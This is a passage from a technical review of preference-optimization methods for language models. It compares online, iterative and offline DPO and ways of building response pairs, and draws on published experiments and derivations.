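Those experiments test the broader prediction that fresh pairs produce steady gains. For summarization, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, for five rounds. In each round, a larger reward model labeled two new responses per prompt. The baseline made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, iterative DPO improved substantially on both the reward score and the win rate against the SFT model, while the baseline leveled off early and then got worse. However, iterative DPO received five times as many labeled pairs, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fresh pairs from that of more pairs.

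For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 32.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 before training. Three rounds of iterative DPO raised the score to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4, while three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3. The shrinking gains fit the theory, but three results would also fit many other explanations. Neither experiment measured coverage, but other researchers have tested whether coverage explains the online advantage.

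Kim and colleagues also tested a moving reference in REBEL, a related method that fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward scores instead of win-or-lose labels. As they predicted, its score peaked and then fell, from 43.8 in the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that subtracted from the reward what earlier rounds had learned reached 44.1 in the fifth round. These differences are about a point, and the paper gives no spread across runs for them.

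### Adding exploration to the DPO loss

Sampling from the current policy is passive exploration, since new kinds of response appear only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail. They construct a problem with two responses in which the reference model rarely produces the better one. For $\beta$ below about 0.087, online DPO stays, with constant probability, at least 1/8 below the best achievable value until it has seen more than $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ pairs. That number is 6 at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. This is a worst case, and it is serious only when the penalty is very weak relative to the rewards.

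Their method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. The current policy writes one response in each pair, and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. Training then minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\alpha > 0$. Because training minimizes this sum, the added term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses and leaves more for others.

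Two other groups published nearly the same idea in the same month. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds $+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log\pi(y|x)]$ to the minimized loss, where $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a fixed policy that developers choose. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives its term a minus sign but maximizes the objective, so the effect is the same. The sign reverses only in the offline version of VPO, which keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ because bad guesses can't be corrected with a fixed dataset.

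The reason for pushing familiar responses down comes from the DPO derivation, in which the reward implied by a policy is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of rewards open, so Cen and colleagues set the average reward of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to zero. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference model, averaging the formula over its responses gives

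$$\beta\log Z = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The left side is the best value that any policy could achieve under the implied reward, so lowering the probability of the reference model's responses raises this value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the term favors the one whose implied reward makes untried responses look most valuable. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism. If the high estimate is right, the policy improves, and if it is wrong, the next labels correct it.

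The number of pairs XPO needs depends on coverability, which measures how well the best single sampling distribution would cover every policy under consideration. In the two-response problem, sampling each response half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2, however skewed the reference model is. XPO's guarantee avoids the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, but it requires an exact minimum of a loss that the new term makes non-convex, so training can get stuck. Cen and colleagues sample both responses from the current policy and prove that the average shortfall per round goes to zero, but their bound contains $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ here limits the size of the reward weights. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 160,000.

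Zhang and colleagues depart further from their derivation. They sample one new response per prompt, rank it with the two already in the dataset, and keep the best and the worst, so some pairs are entirely off-policy. They also update the reference model every round, so in later rounds the term pushes the policy away from its own recent responses instead of the original model's.

The evidence for these terms is clearest in toy problems. In 50 runs of a problem with ten possible responses, Cen and colleagues found that a well-chosen $\alpha$ lost slightly more reward than the baseline over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. In a small example in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), DPO settled on a response that was only locally best, while a version with an exploration term found the best one. For language models, the same paper chose the term's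 weight from values between 1 and $10^{-8}$, so the right amount of exploration still has to be found by trial and error. In a preliminary experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched other forms of iterative DPO with fewer labeled pairs.

### What the assumptions leave out

All of these analyses assume the labeler is correct on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if it is not, the policy converges to the labeler's preferences rather than the true ones. Better coverage then makes the policy learn the labeler's biases more accurately. The convergence result also doesn't apply to labelers that always mark the higher score as the winner, because it requires a target policy at a finite distance $R$, and no such policy can match their labels.

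The proofs also assume that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. This is reasonable for Kim and colleagues, because their loss has a single minimum that standard methods can find when the features are fixed. But a neural network's features change during training, and developers stop after one or two passes over the data. Training on one kind of response can then shift the probability of others in ways that a coverage number does not measure.

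In practice, the hardest responses to learn about are those the policy rarely produces. In one round of 320,000 responses, the number Dong and colleagues generated, a kind of response that the policy produces once in a million samples would appear 0.3 times on average. The labeler cannot reward a response that is never sampled, and more rounds help only if training on other responses happens to make the rare kind more likely. Kim and colleagues' threshold has the same consequence, because the first batch must be large enough to contain useful evidence about the target. Without deliberate exploration, the theory therefore predicts that online DPO will mostly shift probability among responses the model can already produce, and is much less likely to teach it something new.

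## Experiments comparing on-policy and offline pairs

Moving from offline to online DPO usually changes three things at once. The responses come from the policy instead of other models or people, the policy writes them moments before training on them, and a reward model or judge often replaces the people who labeled the fixed dataset. An experiment that changes all three can show that online training gives better results, but not which change was responsible. The number of distinct pairs often changes too, because an online run uses each pair once while an offline run passes repeatedly over the same set.

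### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues compared offline and online training using different response pairs and different labelers. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used three tasks (summarizing texts, answering requests helpfully, and responding harmlessly) and took an existing dataset of human preferences for each. The offline arm trained on the dataset's human-labeled pairs. The online arm used only the dataset's prompts. The policy generated new pairs of responses to them, and PaLM 2-L, the large version of PaLM 2, labeled those pairs.

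On summarization, Guo and colleagues tracked each model's win rate against the SFT model, with Gemini Pro as the judge. The offline model's win rate fell sharply at around step 3,500, which they attribute to overfitting. The online model kept improving and overtook the offline one after about 4,000 steps. At 128 pairs per step, each run had processed about 450,000 pairs by step 3,500. The offline run drew its pairs from a fixed set, while the online run's were all new, so part of the online model's advantage may have come from having more data.

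The human evaluation used the best version of each model, so the offline models were not judged after they had overfitted. Three raters independently scored each response from 1 to 5, and the response with the higher average won. The experiments covered DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss is zero once a pair's margin reaches 1.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
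|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The online version clearly outperformed the offline version in every comparison. The choice of loss also mattered less online, where the three summarization models scored between 3.84 and 3.95, than offline, where they scored between 2.93 and 3.46. Online DPO produced longer responses, which raters may favor, but its summaries were still better when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

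A further test suggests that much of the gain came from the labeler. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization run with smaller PaLM 2 models as the labeler and changed nothing else. With PaLM 2-L, online DPO beat offline DPO, which used older pairs with human labels, in 82.1% of Gemini Pro's comparisons. It won 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters gave the model trained with PaLM 2-XS labels an average of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO.

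But when Guo and colleagues trained a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, on the helpfulness task, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time even with PaLM 2-XS as the labeler, and 89.3% of the time with PaLM 2-L. Fresh pairs can evidently make up for a weak labeler in some settings. However, they did not train any model on the old pairs relabeled by PaLM 2-L, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the responses.

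They also changed the labeler's instructions about which responses to prefer. On the helpfulness task, the original online model wrote about 120 tokens per response. When the prompt told PaLM 2-L to favor responses that were "helpful and short," the average fell to about 90 tokens, and with "helpful and very short" it fell to about 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, though all three models stayed above the SFT model's 3.19. Developers can therefore redirect online training by editing a prompt, where offline training would need a newly labeled dataset, but the policy will follow a bad instruction just as readily as a good one.

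### Why offline training falls behind

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, set up a comparison in which all the preference information came from one source. They used T5 models, an older family from Google, and four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, the procedure was:

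1. Train an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human preferences, and treat its judgments as the truth.
2. Relabel the dataset with the golden model.
3. For the offline arm, train the policy directly on the relabeled pairs.
4. For the online arm, train a much smaller preference model (770 million parameters) on the same relabeled pairs, and use it to label fresh responses from the policy.
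5. Have the golden model compare each trained policy with a fixed, strong baseline.

Here the online arm had the worse labels, because its labeler only approximated the golden model, so an online advantage cannot come from a better labeler. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the online arm had the better labels. The initial shift was also small, because Tang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the policy on all the responses in the datasets. Both arms used the IPO loss.

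Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither arm could gain just by moving further from it. In both arms, the win rate rose with the divergence and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At a given divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Poor tuning of offline training probably does not explain the difference, because they tried many settings for the offline arm and only one for the online arm.

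They then tested several explanations for the gap.

An online run trains on responses from many successive versions of the policy, which might cover the possible responses better than a fixed dataset does. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, since the policy received the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again, also trying other learning rates and regularization strengths. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

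The shuffled copy had the same responses and labels in a different order. Order doesn't change the loss over the whole dataset or its minimum, so the performance gap must come from the path that training takes. In the original order, each pair comes from the policy that trains on it. After shuffling, a policy may train on responses from a much earlier or later one. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped considerably once the order became random enough. Responses therefore need to be recent, but not perfectly so, which suits iterative DPO because its pairs come from a slightly older policy.

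Tang and colleagues tested whether mediocre responses in the dataset hurt offline training. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which was very good, and labeled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that generated its training data.

A policy trained with a DPO-style loss can also rank two responses, by comparing how much training has raised the probability of each. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at around 50% or below. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among offline policies there was little correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate. The offline policies reached this accuracy largely by making the chosen responses less likely and the rejected ones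 even less likely. Neither kind of policy could rank its own samples reliably better than chance.

The problem may lie in losses that raise the probability of one response and lower that of another. Tang and colleagues tried best-of-2, a simpler method that fine-tunes the policy on the better response and ignores the worse one. The online advantage remained on most datasets, but this time training on the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. Order seems to matter much less when training does not lower the probability of rejected responses. If so, timing matters most for the rejected responses, perhaps because lowering the probability of text the policy is already unlikely to write has unpredictable effects on the rest of its output.

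The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between shuffled and ordered data closed faster on two of the three datasets in this test. Coverage may therefore explain more of the online advantage in larger models, and most models in use today are at least as large as the largest one tested here.

Closeness to the policy was the only explanation the experiments did not rule out. In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues built offline datasets from policies saved at different stages of an online run. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from the policy at step 800 worked much better than pairs from steps 800 and 4,000, although both sets contrasted a weaker response with a stronger one. The original dataset, whose responses resembled the SFT model's, was also hard to outperform. In offline training,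 at least one response in each pair apparently has to resemble the policy's outputs at the start of training.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental to alignment, but they don't think offline losses must do worse, because offline training on regularly refreshed data is effectively online. They also describe concurrent work by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, who found that online sampling brings no clear gain when the reward model gives its highest scores to responses like those in the offline dataset. In that case, maximizing the reward requires little movement away from the dataset.

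### When off-policy pairs help more

In Tang and colleagues' setup, the fixed dataset resembled the SFT model's own writing. Developers often use data from stronger models instead, and a policy may have more to learn from those models' responses than from its own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on five open models in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, using the same prompts for off-policy and on-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from various language models. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labeled both kinds.

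Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of off-policy and on-policy pairs. At the start of each round, the latest policy became the reference model. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
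| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, gained most from on-policy pairs, made from its own responses, in both rounds. Zephyr, which had gone through SFT but no preference training, gained more than twice as much from off-policy pairs as from on-policy pairs in the first round. After a first round of off-policy pairs, a round of on-policy pairs raised its score by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round of off-policy pairs. Using on-policy pairs in both rounds left Zephyr 14 points behind the best order.

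The three weaker models generally did better with off-policy pairs, but this evidence is weak. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a score near 5 can have a standard error of up to about three-quarters of a point. The Phi-2 scores all lie within about two points of each other, and the Pythia model barely functions as an assistant at any stage. The difference is clearer for Qwen, which scored 9.3 after two off-policy rounds and 5.8 after two on-policy rounds.

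Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy is still too weak to produce many good responses, so it learns more from a diverse set of pairs written by other models. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits from high-quality pairs, which it can now produce itself. The change between stages is gradual.

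To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues created a third dataset for Zephyr, with both responses in each pair sampled from Llama 3 and therefore off-policy. GPT-4 Turbo judged these responses better than the UltraFeedback ones, preferring a random Llama response to the chosen UltraFeedback response 58.8% of the time after length control. The Llama pairs were also less diverse. Diversity was measured by how much the policy's log-probabilities differ between the two responses in a pair, and for the Llama pairs this difference stayed close to zero.

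In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as on-policy pairs (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After a round of UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised the score by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for on-policy pairs and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. These results fit the idea that diversity matters first and quality later.

Response quality probably doesn't explain why Zephyr's own pairs beat the Llama pairs in the second round, because Zephyr scored 20.8 at that point and Llama 3 scored 24.6. Closeness to the policy, the factor that Tang and colleagues identified, could account for the difference. The evidence is weak, though, because the two versions of Zephyr had almost the same win rate before the correction for length, 36.9% with Zephyr's own pairs and 37.0% with the Llama pairs.

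Sun and colleagues also offer a test for deciding which kind of pair to use next. They argue that the better source is the one closer to the distribution of text that the labeler's preferences imply. If the two sources write very different text, finding the closer one reduces to checking whose responses the labeler prefers:

1. For each of about 2,000 prompts, take two responses from the current policy and two from the off-policy dataset.
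2. Have the labeler compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the dataset's responses win more often, train on off-policy pairs. Otherwise, train on on-policy pairs.

They estimate that this takes 3.2% as much compute as one training pass over the full dataset. Before any preference training, the policy's own responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula for this score gives the dataset's share, but the results fit only if it is the policy's share.) By this test, on-policy pairs were the better choice for Llama 3 and off-policy pairs for the other two, which agrees with the training results. After one off-policy round, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs did then work better.

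The test failed for Zephyr after an on-policy first round. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, yet off-policy pairs then raised its score by 8.5 points and on-policy pairs by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the on-policy responses, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to the UltraFeedback responses only 46% of the time. The 58% and 46% figures come from different judges and slightly different comparisons, but we would expect such a gap if training had improved Zephyr's responses more by PairRM's ratings than by GPT-4 Turbo's. A test that relies on the training labeler cannot detect this difference.

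With the SLiC loss, the pattern was similar for the three models that Sun and colleagues tried, with one exception. Llama 3 scored 28.9 after an off-policy round, then fell to 12.7 after an on-policy one, about half its score before any training. Two on-policy rounds brought the same model to 39.5. This drop did not occur with DPO, so a schedule that works for one loss may fail badly for another. The test is also limited to choosing one source or the other, and Sun and colleagues leave better ways of blending the two to future research.

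### Who writes the chosen response

The experiments so far have treated each pair as a unit, but its two responses can come from different sources. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. For each prompt, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five responses. All their scores are averages over three training runs.

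On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 36.5. Using the second-best response as rejected instead of the worst lowered the score only to 33.6. Using the second-worst response as chosen, with the worst still rejected, lowered it to 25.8. In a separate experiment, improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the reward gap within each pair stayed about the same. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only about 1 point.

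This matters for online training because some recipes keep a fixed set of good responses as chosen and sample only the rejected ones from the policy. Pan and colleagues show that such a recipe is almost the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The DPO gradient for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

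If $\beta$ is small, the margin is near zero and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is about one-half for every pair. The term for the rejected response then averages out to zero, because that response comes from the policy itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

That leaves $\beta/2$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. Experiments also show that sampling fresh rejected responses adds little when the chosen responses are fixed. On UltraFeedback, online DPO with fixed chosen responses scored 37.6, and fine-tuning on the same responses scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

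In ordinary online DPO, the policy writes both responses, so no outside text shows it what a better answer looks like and the label has to carry all the information. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the policy can become. But their own theory suggests that this limit is not strict. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO loss is lowest at

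$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this is the distribution of the chosen responses, so the policy learns to imitate them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen-to-rejected ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected is scaled up about 1,000 times. The policy can then concentrate on the kinds of response that win most often and become better than the average chosen response. This is presumably how Llama 3 gained 20 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment from pairs it had generated itself.

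Pan and colleagues also mixed a small share of on-policy data into the UltraFeedback pairs. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2. When the chosen responses were poor, the same shares raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. Math scores on GSM8K improved by about a point, but with good chosen responses the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 58.6 to about 56.5. A small amount of on-policy data thus gave much of the benefit one might expect from a full online run. Pan and colleagues did not go above 20%, citing earlier reports that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

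### Improving the offline loss

Another way to close the gap is to keep the fixed dataset and change the loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, acknowledge that online training may often give better results than offline training but argue that offline methods still deserve study, especially those that go beyond DPO. Their main criticism of DPO is that it changes the policy even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. They prove that any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO will make the policy worse on those prompts if it improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor.

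Suppose that people prefer one of two responses 62% of the time and that the ideal policy reproduces this split. If the reference model already does so, there is nothing to correct. But DPO increases the probability of the better response regardless of the starting point. With a reward gap of 0.5, it raises that probability to 73% when $\beta = 1$ and to 99.6% when $\beta = 0.1$. Fresh pairs would not help, because under the Bradley-Terry model they do not change the minimum of the loss.

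Moving from 62% to 73% is an improvement if the goal is the highest reward, but a distortion if the model should reflect the variety of human preferences. Hu and colleagues take the second view and propose losses, called EXPO, that explicitly penalize departures from the reference model without treating the policy as a hidden reward model. They report higher win rates than DPO and related methods on real preference data. If those gains hold up elsewhere, some of the problems that seem to come from a shortage of fresh data may instead come from the loss, which developers could fix without sampling new responses.

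## Experiments on building pairs from several samples

Developers who train on the policy's own responses must also decide how to pair them. They can sample two responses per prompt and compare them, or sample more and choose which to pair. Many iterative recipes pair the best of several samples with the worst, but experiments on this choice seem to contradict one another. Pairs with a wide gap in quality worked better in some experiments and pairs with a narrow gap worked better in others, while in a recent experiment random pairs did about as well as carefully selected ones.

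### Ways to pair the samples

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 2.1, 1.6, 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0. They form 28 possible pairs, and developers can select from these in several ways:

- Compare two samples directly, which makes the other six unnecessary. Two of these scores drawn at random differ by 1.25 on average.
- Pair the best with the worst, here 2.1 with −1.0, for a gap of 3.1.
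- Pair the best with a random other response, or use all 28 pairs. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) uses both as baselines.
- Use every pair with a gap above some threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, nine pairs qualify, and five of them share the same rejected response.
- Pair correct responses with incorrect ones, if a rule can check the answers.
- Pair responses that are close together, such as 1.6 with 1.4.

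If the scores are true Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap between them determines how reliable the label is. A single comparison would favor the higher-scored response 96% of the time with a gap of 3.1, but only 55% of the time with a gap of 0.2.

Pairing a correct sample with an incorrect one requires samples of both kinds, and how often a prompt produces both depends on its difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time, two samples are both right or both wrong, and so yield no pair, in 58% of cases. With eight samples, this falls to 6%. If the policy solves the problem 95% of the time, even eight samples yield no pair in 66% of cases. GRPO does not need pairs because it uses the score of every sample.

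The number of evaluations also depends on the labeler. A reward model scores eight responses in eight evaluations. A judge that compares two responses at a time can need ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight, while a pair sampled directly needs only one.

### What more samples add

Each extra sample widens the gap between best and worst by less than the one before. The table shows the expected gap for normally distributed scores, in standard deviations, and the average increase per added sample. The last column gives the maximum KL divergence from the policy that choosing the best of $n$ samples can produce.

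| Samples | Expected best-worst gap | Gain per added sample | Best-of-$n$ KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.09 | 1.84 |

The scores in the example have a standard deviation of about 1.03, so their gap of 3.1 is close to the expected value for eight samples. *BEACON* (2025) bases a stopping rule for iterative DPO on the diminishing returns. It starts with three samples per prompt and decides as it goes whether to draw more, up to 16. The average number it draws tends to fall in later rounds.

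This is the bound given earlier for best-of-$n$ exploration. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A response is the best of $n$ only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ samples could be the one that wins. Selection therefore multiplies the response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses is

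$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result is exact if no two responses have the same score, and ties can only lower it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with similar bounds for other measures of divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that a simpler estimate, which is about $\log n$ when each response is rare, can be too high by $(n-1)/n$.

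By comparison, the reinforcement learning run that Dong and colleagues cite moved the policy by a log-ratio of about 25, and best-of-$n$ sampling would need roughly 200 billion samples per prompt to match that. But the bound applies only to the chosen responses. A policy that learned to imitate them would stay within it, while DPO also pushes the policy away from the rejected responses, which can move it much further.

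### Errors at the extremes

The highest score reflects both the quality of the response and how much the labeler overrates it. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses therefore selects for the labeler's mistakes as well as for quality.

Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with response length, both are normally distributed, and length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens. With two samples, the chosen response is on average 34 tokens longer than the rejected one. With best-versus-worst pairing, the difference rises to 85 tokens for eight samples and 106 for 16. The real difference in quality grows in the same proportion, so the labels do not get worse, but each pair trains the policy more strongly to write longer responses. One remedy is to filter the pairs by length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-versus-worst pairing from four samples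 that drops any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Rare, large errors are more damaging because they almost always land at the extremes. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) gives an example from a widely used dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies a 99.8% probability that the wrong answer is better. The policy's own probabilities favored the correct answer.

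In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of best-versus-worst pairing. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuning the base versions first. Each model generated up to 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, or 400 in one case. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and one round of DPO followed.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 23.8 before training. Training on pairs of the best and worst samples raised the score to 31.9 with two samples, 45.2 with five and 46.9 with 20, but it fell to 43.0 with 60 samples and 42.0 with 400. The training loss kept falling as the number of samples grew, so beyond 20 samples the policy was getting better at separating the pairs without writing better responses.

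Xiao and colleagues then kept the samples and changed the pairing. They located responses by their distance from the average score for the prompt, in standard deviations (SD). These are some of the results with 400 samples:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 42.0 |
| Best | 2 SD below average | 49.1 |
| Best | Average | 48.2 |
| Best | 1 SD above average | 42.3 |
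| Best | 2 SD above average | 28.4 |
| 2 SD above average | 2 SD below average | 50.7 |
| 2 SD above average | Worst | 39.4 |

Pairs of good responses that were close in quality did worst, which fits the Bradley-Terry model, since their labels are the least reliable. Pairs with the widest gap did not do best either, because they included the very worst response. Replacing the worst of 400 responses with a merely poor one added 7 to 11 points. The worst response is probably obviously broken, so the policy can learn to avoid it without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

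Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation of the loss, since the gap between the extreme reward scores grows roughly as $2\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. That formula overstates the gap at these sample sizes, and the DPO loss depends on the policy's log-ratios, not the reward model's scores. Their explanation therefore works only if the log-ratios also separate the extreme pairs widely, which the low training loss suggests they do.

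Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the worst of five samples and choosing the best of all $n$. With this pairing, all four models improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. But the gain from extra sampling is modest. The developers of the five-sample dataset used for comparison reported 48.2 for DPO on the same Llama model, and 400 samples with the better pairing reached 49.1.

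For image generation, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled four images per prompt and compared pairs with the largest score gap, all six pairs, and pairs with the smallest gap. The largest gaps worked best and the smallest worst. Xiao and colleagues saw best-versus-worst pairing start to fail only with more than four samples.

### Choosing pairs before labeling

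A reward model can easily score every sample, but human labels are expensive, so developers need to choose which pairs to label before they know which response is better. They can use the policy's margin in the DPO loss, which is near zero when the policy has not yet learned to prefer either response.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this signal on Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the base model and trained it with offline DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The resulting policy wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. In each arm, they selected one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt: the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. PairRM, the small preference model that Sun and colleagues also used, labeled only the selected pair, so every arm used the same number of labels. The arms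 also shared the same starting policy and reference model.

Pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results at every training-set size, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. The same order held when Yang and colleagues ranked pairs across the whole set of prompts instead of within each prompt. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins also gave a better policy than training on all 20,000.

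The weights in the DPO gradient may explain this. Yang and colleagues report an average gap of 21.5 between the log-ratios for the most extreme selection, or a margin of about 2.15 at their $\beta$ of 0.1. Such a pair has a weight of about 0.10 if the label agrees with the policy and 0.90 if it disagrees, compared with about 0.5 for a pair with a margin near zero. The label agreed with the policy for 63% of the pairs with the largest margins within each prompt, compared with 55% of those with the smallest.

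Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds of 10,000 prompts, keeping 5,000 pairs from each. With random selection, the policy improved for a round or two and then declined. Selecting the pairs with the smallest margins improved it in all three rounds and beat a single round with all 30,000 prompts.

They also used the smallest-margin rule to compare three ways of spreading 30,000 prompts over the rounds. The percentages are win rates against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.

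| Prompts per round | Win rate, PairRM as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 in each round | 19.6% | 13.1% |
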